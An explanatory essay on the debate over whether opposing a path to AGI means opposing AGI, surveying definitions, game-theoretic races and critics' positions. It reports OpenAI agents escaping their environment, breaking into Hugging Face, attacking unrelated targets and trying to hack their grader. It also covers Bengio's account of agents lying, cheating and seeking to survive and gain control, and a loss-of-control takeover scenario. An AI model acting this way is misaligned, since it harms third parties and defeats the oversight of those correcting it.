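# Opposing a path to AGI, opposing AGI itself, and the fear that others will build it less safely

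## The two disputes and the ideas they rest on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and scientists, campaigners, politicians and some of the companies' own employees object to how they are doing it. Many of these objectors say they have nothing against AGI itself, only the path towards it, which can mean the technical method, the pace, the builder or the safety conditions.

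In a familiar exchange, a critic objects to how a company is building AGI. Someone replies that the critic actually opposes AGI itself, since no company could satisfy the critic and still build it. The company or an ally then adds that if the company stopped, someone less careful would build AGI.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports an objection to the race and the usual reply, both made on September 8, 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said he was leaving over its race with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was not responding to Coxon, but he gave the usual reply: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Even Anthropic has been accused of "doomerism" for calling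 for regulation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The exchange contains two disputes, one about meaning and one about consequences. The first is whether objecting to a path to AGI amounts to objecting to AGI itself. Someone who objects only to the path would drop the objection if the builder changed the features they dislike, while someone who objects to AGI itself would still object however, whenever and by whomever it was built. At least some critics clearly object to the path rather than to AGI. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public condemnation of Anthropic, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

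The dispute about consequences is over whether one developer's restraint would make anybody safer. Developers who doubt it rely on the "someone else will" argument: they should build AGI because otherwise a less careful developer will build it first. This argument depends on the dispute about meaning, because anyone who uses it ranks one way of reaching AGI below another and so grants that the path matters. Amodei (2026) grants this explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the question was never just whether to build AI but also how. He then calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. A developer in this position can still argue that critics' conditions rule out every workable path, but not that one path is as good as another.

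The argument's force also depends on what the critic asks for. Against someone who opposes AGI as such, it needs the further premise that AGI is coming anyway, because if nobody builds AGI, there is no careless developer to fear. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacks this premise as a story that the builders tell about themselves. Against someone who objects only to the path, the argument applies only where the requested change would make the developer lose its lead. Slowing down would have that effect, though publishing a test result probably would not. Some critics want a rule for everyone. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, asks Anthropic to stop and also to push for laws that bind its competitors. Against him, the argument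 has to shift to developers whom such laws could not reach.

### AGI and its competing definitions

AGI has no generally accepted definition, and a machine can count as AGI under one definition but not another. OpenAI defines it, in Axios's wording, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that could do people's mental work in most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military.

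*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive ability rather than economic output. An AGI must match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from recent experience. A model with only that gap could not score above 90%, but it might still outperform people at most paid work and so be AGI by OpenAI's definition.

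More evidence about what models can do will not settle such a case. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that the developers' definitions also leave unclear whether the comparison is with the best person at a task, an average one or one picked at random.

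Which definition of AGI people choose has practical effects on both disputes. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke of AGI as arriving, according to Axios. People who accept that can no longer prevent AGI and can only object to what comes next, while people who use a stricter definition still have something to prevent. The definition can also have financial consequences. *Pathways to AGI* describes an agreement that excluded Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, from the benefits of any AGI that OpenAI built, and a leaked definition that tied AGI to a sum of 100 billion dollars. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences over what it is.

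Some researchers would drop the term AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that it creates an "illusion of consensus", in which people seem to share an aim but understand it differently. Objectors also have a reason not to rely on the term too heavily. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), observes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI need not match people at everything to be very useful or very dangerous; it only has to surpass them at enough things. A rule that took effect at 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore come too late.

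### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In 1965 Good imagined "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

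People now call this loop, in which AI helps to build its successor, recursive self-improvement, but they use the term in a strong and a weak sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". Three months later Amodei used it for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which he wrote was starting to happen across the industry. A critic who accuses a company of pursuing recursive self-improvement may therefore mean something already under way or something still to come. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both researchers at Meta, propose that developers aim instead for AI that does research together with people, which they think is both safer and easier to achieve.

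Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, or in Pachocki's phrase to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to accomplish its task, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar. Alignment is difficult because training covers a limited range of situations, and developers cannot be sure how a system will generalise to others.

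An incident in the summer of 2026 showed the problem. A group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki says the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what their training had taught them elsewhere. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

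Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Misalignment alone is not loss of control, because people can switch off or retrain a misaligned system as long as it cannot resist or escape. The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears a group of more capable agents with the same faults, which he thinks could within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Anthropic acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might raise the danger, since any flaw in how people monitor and shape one system would then matter for the successors it builds.

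### Two games about trust

Bessent's remark describes a collective-action problem, in which each party makes a sensible choice but they all like the result less than one they could have reached together. If the front row at a concert stands up to see better, the row behind has to stand too, and soon everyone is standing, with the same view as before but less comfort. Anyone who sits down alone can't see past the people standing in front.

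Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its terms, that standing audience is in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and a game can have more than one.

The most famous game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues trace it to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it at RAND in 1950. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, named it. In the game, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. The same structure can arise when people share a resource they can use up. Suppose two crews fish the same lake, and each either limits its catch or overfishes. The table shows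 their earnings, with crew 1's first.

| | Crew 2 limits its catch | Crew 2 overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 limits its catch | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Crew 1 overfishes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If crew 2 limits its catch, crew 1 earns 4 by overfishing and 3 by limiting its own. If crew 2 overfishes, crew 1 earns 2 by overfishing and 1 by limiting its catch. So both overfish and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both limited their catch.

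Trust alone does not give the crews a reason to hold back. Let *q* be the chance that crew 2 holds back. Crew 1's expected payoff is then 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* from restraint and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q* from overfishing. Overfishing is better by 1 for every value of *q*, even when crew 1 is certain that crew 2 will hold back. A fine of more than 1 for overfishing would change the payoffs so that restraint is always the better choice, if somebody can detect the offence and collect the money.

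Repeated interaction can have a similar effect. Abraham and colleagues cite the standard result that players can keep cooperating if they care enough about the future and know of no final round, because each can punish a betrayal later. If they know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

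The stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, resembles the prisoner's dilemma but has a different remedy. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Hunter 2 goes for the stag | Hunter 2 goes for a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 goes for the stag | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Hunter 1 goes for a hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither hunter wants to desert a partner who stays, because 4 is more than 2. But a hunter who expects the other to leave does better hunting hares. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares apart are therefore both Nash equilibria, and which one the hunters reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If the partner stays with probability *q*, hunting the stag yields 4*q* on average and hunting hares yields a certain 2, so the stag is the better choice only if *q* is above one half. If a hare were worth 3,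 *q* would have to be above three quarters. Two friends who have agreed to move a piano early on a Sunday morning face the same choice. Each will gladly come if the other does, and a phone call the night before is usually enough to reassure them both.

A phone call would not help the fishing crews, who need a fine or the prospect of retaliation. So it matters a great deal which game a real contest resembles. Abraham and colleagues find that a race between two countries to AGI can resemble either one, depending on whether the gain from arriving first outweighs the risk that rushing creates for both.

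### The state of development in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading developers. All three are based in the United States or belong to an American company, and Amodei holds that any slowdown should preserve the American lead over China. The companies are open about their aims. Pachocki lists an automated AI researcher and a "personal AGI" for everyone among OpenAI's goals, and Anthropic subtitled its June essay "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement, and its implications". Investors are funding the attempt on a large scale. Anthropic's share sale on November 19 raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes that newsletter, organised the statement against Anthropic.

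AI now does a growing share of AI developers' work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it writes most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic counted 80% of its code as AI-written in May 2026, according to Salvaggio, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the figure was more than 90% by the time the company filed for its share sale. Anthropic also says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

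Writing code is only part of research, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. METR, an independent evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, tried to measure the progress directly. According to Salvaggio's summary of its report, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

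Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern". People there still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he is not saying a great acceleration is the right choice for the research community as a whole.

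## What people object to: the method, the pace, the builder or the goal

A resident who opposes a new airport might dislike the runway's location, the rushed construction, the firm in charge or air travel itself, and we could find out which by asking her what would have to change before she accepted it. The same question distinguishes objections to AGI. People who object to the method would accept AGI that works differently, those who object to the pace would accept it later or under certain conditions, and those who object to the builder would accept it from someone else. People who object to the goal would not accept AGI from anyone, or they think researchers should not be aiming at it.

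Many objectors have more than one target. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, has written a proposal about which kinds of AI to build and signed the statement against Anthropic. His institute also organised a petition about the conditions for building superintelligence. Developers object to some paths too. Amodei, for example, objects to a builder when he says that authoritarian states must not reach AGI first.

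### The method

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls on governments to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence. The goal he objects to is a particular kind of system. He reads the letters A-G-I as three separate properties. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's input or oversight. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle and how well it adapts to new ones. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. What he calls full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a much higher standard than the well-educated adult Hendrycks and colleagues use.

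Many existing systems lack at least one of these properties. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go superbly but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot that answers hard questions on any subject is general and intelligent, but a person decides what to do with the answers.

Aguirre's case against combining generality, autonomy and high capability rests mainly on control. A chess program can surprise its makers with a move, but it can only play chess. A general system isn't limited in this way, because its makers train it to predict text and find out afterwards what else it can do. This matters less while the system only gives answers, since somebody still has to act on them. An autonomous system acts for itself, and if it is also more capable than its overseers, they cannot reliably foresee or correct what it does.

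He has other reasons that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Only a system with all three properties could replace people wholesale instead of helping them. He argues that even if such a system did exactly what its owners wanted, it could concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and a state afraid of a rival's AGI might go to war over it.

Aguirre proposes two kinds of rule. One is meant to prevent superintelligence by setting hard limits on computation, starting at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total to produce a model's output, including its training, and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. No model had reached the total limit when he wrote in March 2025. He estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would have needed close to the per-second limit to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person.

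Such limits might still allow an AGI powerful enough to do great damage, so Aguirre adds a rule about liability. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, whether or not the developers were at fault, and in some cases individuals would face criminal charges. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would remain under the ordinary rules and pay only if they were at fault. He expects companies to respond by not building full AGI until they can make it controllable.

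The limits on computation would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, a developer working within the limit could, after three years, match a model that would once have needed about 16 times as much computation (2.5³). He accepts that governments might have to lower the limits.

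Aguirre wants tool AI instead of AGI. Tool AI can be powerful as long as people's control over it keeps up. It includes narrow systems with superhuman skill, general systems of roughly human ability, and systems that answer questions but never act. Developers could also combine these into a general, highly capable system, provided that people can follow how the parts work together. Narrow systems can do a great deal with little computation. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

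When a tool acts on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of some event and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other safety-critical machines. The reason could come from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down. In 2025 this worked for quite short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hoped AI would extend it to much larger programs.

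Tool AI has drawbacks and dangers of its own. Aguirre admits that some cures would take longer to find without AGI. He also expects tool AI to put many people out of work, and without strong safeguards it could help someone make chemical weapons. He asks whether people could manage even these systems and answers "a clear...maybe". Generality, capability and autonomy are also hard to keep apart. He notes that pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

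Aguirre doesn't rule out building AGI later. He writes that people may one day choose to create "some form of genuinely controllable AGI", or even decide that machines would run the world better. He wants them to make that choice with deep scientific understanding and after a worldwide discussion. He therefore objects to a path to AGI rather than AGI itself, judging by what would have to change, although his conditions are political as well as technical.

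Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, thinks the danger lies in agency, the ability to act on the world to achieve goals, which is close to Aguirre's autonomy. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traces the year's incidents to how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of writing by people who had goals of their own. Trial-and-error training then makes any behavior that earned a reward more likely, and the finished system behaves as if it were still seeking rewards. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a system may pursue both without being asked.

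Bengio expects the misbehaviour to get worse unless developers change the training, because more capable models are better at finding such strategies. He blames "the path these companies are choosing" and says that a different training method, together with effective governance, can correct it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to such agents called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with a probability. If a doctor asked whether a drug would shrink a tumour, the system would weigh the competing theories by how well they fit the evidence and report how likely the drug was to work. Its training would not reward it for what happened to the patient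 afterwards.

Today's language models start by learning to reproduce what people write, whether or not it is true. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why somebody wrote a sentence. The sentence might be true, or its author might be mistaken or trying to sell something, and the system would estimate how likely each explanation is.

Bengio and colleagues expect the mathematics of the design to keep hidden goals out. Before the system uses any data, each extra bit of information in a theory halves its probability. Ten bits of instructions for a hidden agent would therefore divide the probability by 1,024, and an elaborate scheme would probably take many more than ten. Scheming would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions, so a theory with a hidden agent would tend to fit the data less well.

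Even a system without goals can influence what it predicts. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may win her votes. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The system would also start afresh with each question, so it would have no memory in which to develop a plan, and it would learn from a fixed set of data, not from the results of its own actions.

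Scientist AI could also check other systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the risk exceeded a limit that people had set. Bengio launched an organisation called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such an AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. According to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026), LawZero has since produced a formal safety case for it, which is a structured argument that the system is safe.

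Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users of their design could bring back some of the dangers of goal-seeking by asking it for plans of action. Users could even turn the system into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. A safer method would therefore still need rules about how people use it.

Bengio and colleagues clearly don't object to the goal, since one of their three intended uses for Scientist AI is to help researchers build superintelligence more safely. Scientist AI might itself be AGI under some definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues test cognitive abilities but not whether a system acts independently. A good enough Scientist AI, or one of Aguirre's larger combinations of tools, could therefore score highly on their scale, though neither would be AGI by Aguirre's own definition.

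### The pace and the conditions

Few people who object to the pace of AI development would be satisfied by more time alone, because they want to use the time for something. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. Amodei's proposals for pacing have a similar purpose.

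By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute was asking for a halt that depended on conditions instead of a set number of months. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

The signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Bengio also signed. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among roughly the first 50,000, along with religious leaders and prominent figures from the left and the right. The Future of Life Institute's count later passed 71,000. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence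 For Now*, thezvi cites a poll by the organisers in which 64% agreed with the position and 5% supported the status quo.

The two conditions are independent, so scientists could agree that a design was safe and the public could still refuse it. People might have good reasons to refuse, because the institute's list of concerns includes economic obsolescence and the loss of dignity, which even a perfectly controllable superintelligence could cause. The statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be, or who would measure public support and in which countries.

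The statement also does not promise that the prohibition would ever end. The words "not lifted before" make the conditions necessary for lifting it but not sufficient, so both people who want a permanent ban and people who hope to lift it in five years can sign. The statement covers only superintelligence, so a signatory can consistently welcome AGI that stays near the human level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a halt now. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. The nonprofit spent two decades on alignment theory before turning mainly to campaigning. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on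 large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

Yudkowsky also wanted a ceiling on the computation anyone may use for training, which governments would lower year by year as training became more efficient. This would address the weakness in Aguirre's limits, but it would also be much stricter. Aguirre set his first limit above what the largest model of the time had used, while Yudkowsky would have stopped training runs that were already possible.

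Yudkowsky has said that he does not object to superintelligence as such. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that aligning one is not impossible in principle. He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But people don't have that textbook, and he thinks they won't get a second try if the first attempt goes wrong. In *Time* he suggested that working out how to make superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. The title of MIRI's draft treaty for enforcing a halt likewise refers to preventing the "premature" creation of superintelligence.

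Yudkowsky and Soares object to the present path, though they want a very large change. Bengio thinks he knows roughly what a safer design would look like and wants people to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows enough yet, so no developer can satisfy them by switching to a different design today.

### The builder

Some people care most about who will hold the power AGI brings. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its interests.

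According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. The center also says that in February the company dropped the unilateral pause commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models.

People who want opposite things from AI signed the statement. They include Soares, Aguirre and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Co-founders of AI companies signed too, including Igor Babuschkin of Elon Musk's xAI and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says the signatories disagree about almost everything but all see a danger in any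 company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good".

The signatories differ on what would have to change for them to accept AGI. Soares would object to any company that tried to build superintelligence with present knowledge. Verdon wants faster progress, so he presumably objects to Anthropic's conduct and ambitions, not to the technology. In the statement, the signatories ask people to reject Anthropic's attempt to amass power but do not say who should build AGI instead, or whether anybody should.

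Anthropic could meet some of the charges without making AI any safer. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the complaint as partly about the gap between the company's image and its conduct. Anthropic could close that gap if it stopped presenting itself as a safety company and kept building the same models. It could answer the charge of racing only by slowing down or stopping. The statement notes that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, so that charge applies to them too.

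Anyone who objects only to the builder needs to have a better one in mind. For tool AI, Aguirre suggests governments under democratic oversight, nonprofits such as Mozilla, and organisations with very widely shared ownership. He is wary of models that anybody can download and modify, because users can remove the safety measures. The signatories who favour open-source AI would probably disagree, since they want many more people to be able to build AI. Changing the builder also would not fix the faults that Bengio finds in the training, which would be as dangerous in a public laboratory as in a private company.

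### AGI as a goal

People can reject AGI as a research goal without saying that nobody should ever build it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) do this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

- Illusion of consensus: the apparent agreement about AGI hides disagreements about what research is for.
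- Supercharging bad science: vague goals lead to vague experiments. Researchers have claimed, for example, that a model shows imagination because it can link an object to its surroundings, without asking whether human imagination is anything like that.
- Presuming value-neutrality: intelligence, like health, involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having, and a purely technical definition conceals the judgement.
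- Goal lottery: goals can win through money, fashion or luck instead of merit. Researchers chase top scores on popular tests because the scores bring reputation and funding, although they say little about how well a model works in practice.
- Generality debt: if a system is supposed to do anything, its developers can put off deciding what it should do. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning and notes that most papers never define the word.
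- Normalised exclusion: the people whom AI will affect have little say in its goals, and neither do experts in the fields it is supposed to master. The cost of computation shuts out even leading universities.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many different, specific goals and that a wider range of people help set them. Researchers could, for instance, spread their computing power over several approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

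They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They answer that people usually want AGI as a goal because it promises to unite the field behind one vision, and that uniting behind one vision conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that the word carries so many hopes and fears that even careful researchers would feed the hype. But they concede that some work on AGI might avoid the traps.

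None of this is a case for a ban. If researchers working on separate problems in medicine, law and engineering ended up with a system that could do most cognitive work, the six traps would not be a reason to switch it off. The argument also does not depend on AGI being impossible or far away, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect AGI to arrive and need regulation.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who signed the statement against Anthropic, go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that those ideas explain why so many people in AI treat AGI as an obvious thing to build.

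Gebru and Torres's other main argument is that engineers can't test AGI as they test other products, under the conditions in which people will normally use them. If a company advertises "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise the argument, there are no normal conditions in which to test it. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of attempting AGI.

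The argument about testing applies to every builder and would not weaken with time, so it comes close to an objection to AGI itself, though how close depends on how AGI is defined. Engineers could test a system that has to perform a long, fixed list of tasks, but nobody could test one in every possible environment. The argument about eugenics concerns the motives for building AGI. Bad motives might explain whose interests developers overlook, but they would not by themselves show that a system was unsafe.

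Calls for a permanent ban are less common. The campaign group Stop AI wants one on superintelligence because it fears human extinction and mass unemployment. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also signed the statement against Anthropic, says nobody should build superintelligence without proof that people can control it, a condition he doubts anyone can ever meet.

Someone might object to AGI itself, even if it were safe, because they think machines that outdo people at everything would make human effort pointless. Aguirre expresses some of this concern when he warns against building a "successor species", though he would still leave the final choice to humanity.

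### Positions by target

| Position | Main target | What would satisfy it | View of AGI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Method: combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Reliable control, deep scientific understanding and a choice made by humanity as a whole | Possibly acceptable later |
| Bengio and colleagues | Method: training AI to pursue goals | Trustworthy AI without goals of its own, which could also check agents | Acceptable by a safer method, as is superintelligence |
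| Statement on Superintelligence | Conditions | At least a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Takes no position; covers only superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Pace and present methods | A halt now, then a far better understanding of alignment, which may take decades | Superintelligence possible in principle, but not with present knowledge |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Builder: Anthropic | Not stated; the signatories would disagree | Takes no position |
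| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Goal: AGI as the aim of research | Many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people | Rejects it as a research goal, without asking for a ban |
| Gebru and Torres | Goal: the attempt to build AGI | Work on defined tasks that engineers can test | Rejects building any system meant to do everything |
| Stop AI | Goal: the existence of superintelligence | Only a permanent ban | Rejects superintelligence for good |

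## When opposing the path amounts to opposing AGI

Someone can reject one means to an end and still want the end. A woman who turns down a lift from a drunk driver because it is too dangerous still wants to get home, and she would accept a lift from somebody sober. This is true even if no other car will pass that night.

Critics who say that an objection to the path is really an objection to AGI therefore need a claim about the objection's effects, not its logic. They can argue that if everyone did what the objector asked, nobody would build AGI, or it would take so long that the difference would hardly matter. They have four arguments for this: only one path is close to success, nobody can meet the objectors' conditions, delay is itself a loss, and narrow objections add to a general hostility to technology.

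### When only one path is close

The leading developers all use roughly the same training method, which is far ahead of alternatives such as Bengio's Scientist AI. If no other method will produce AGI soon, stopping this one also stops AGI for now, whatever the objector thinks of AGI in principle.

Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* adds that nobody knows exactly where the path to AGI begins. It cites four DeepMind researchers who proposed in 2021 that learning from reward could be enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. Few researchers agreed, but if the four were right, enlarging existing systems might lead to AGI. A rule that reliably prevented AGI would then have to restrict the size of these systems, along with almost any other improvement that might bring AGI closer, so an objection to one method could extend to most AI research.

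Even if opposing the present method amounts to opposing AGI for now, the two positions differ in the long run. Someone who would accept AGI built by a slower method in 2045 and someone who would never accept it have reason to support different research until then. The present method is ahead partly because developers have spent much more on it. Other methods might catch up if investors and governments paid for them, though nobody can say how quickly.

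The blurred boundary is a bigger problem for a ban on AGI than for an objection to one feature of its development. Transpolitica itself prefers conditions that rule out dangerous shortcuts but not AGI. It proposes that developers put as much effort into making AI safe and beneficial as they put into making it more capable. A company could follow that rule and still build AGI by the present method, only more slowly or at greater expense.

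### Conditions that nobody can meet

Accepting AGI only on conditions that can never be met amounts to opposing it, even for someone who has no objection to AGI itself. Critics suspect that demands for proof of safety, scientific consensus or public consent are such conditions.

When a condition rules out all AGI, that sometimes counts more against AGI than against the objector. An objector might accept only AGI that people can control. If it turned out that nobody could ever control AGI, her condition would rule out all of it, but only because every AGI would have the fault she worried about.

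Conditions that even a safe AGI would fail are harder to defend. Requiring mathematical proof that a system would stay harmless in every situation could rule out a harmless system. So could requiring scientists to agree that it is safe, because they can disagree for decades about something true. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that rules allowing AGI only once it meets safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, but he warns that regulators could find it difficult in practice to specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

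Criteria can be demanding without being impossible to meet. In one of Bostrom's models, researchers test a system repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator required ten passes in a row and the risk stayed the same throughout. A system with a 1% risk would pass all ten about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), one with a 10% risk about 35% of the time, and one with a 50% risk about once in a thousand attempts. The hard part would be devising tests whose results track the real risk so closely.

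The less likely developers are to meet an objector's condition, the longer it could delay AGI. Suppose AGI is otherwise ready, the objector will accept it once developers meet her condition, and everybody waits until then. If the chance of meeting the condition is *p* each year, the expected wait is 1/*p* years, and the chance of still waiting after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of meeting the condition each year | Expected wait | Still waiting after 20 years | Still waiting after 50 years | Never built | Never built, if the halt could become permanent |
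|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 36% | 8% | 0% | 16% |
| 1% | 100 years | 82% | 61% | 0% | 50% |
| 0% | Forever | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column includes a 1% chance, in each year that the condition goes unmet, that the halt becomes a permanent ban. This makes little difference if developers are likely to meet the condition soon, but if their chance of meeting it is only 1% a year, there is about a 50% chance that AGI never arrives.

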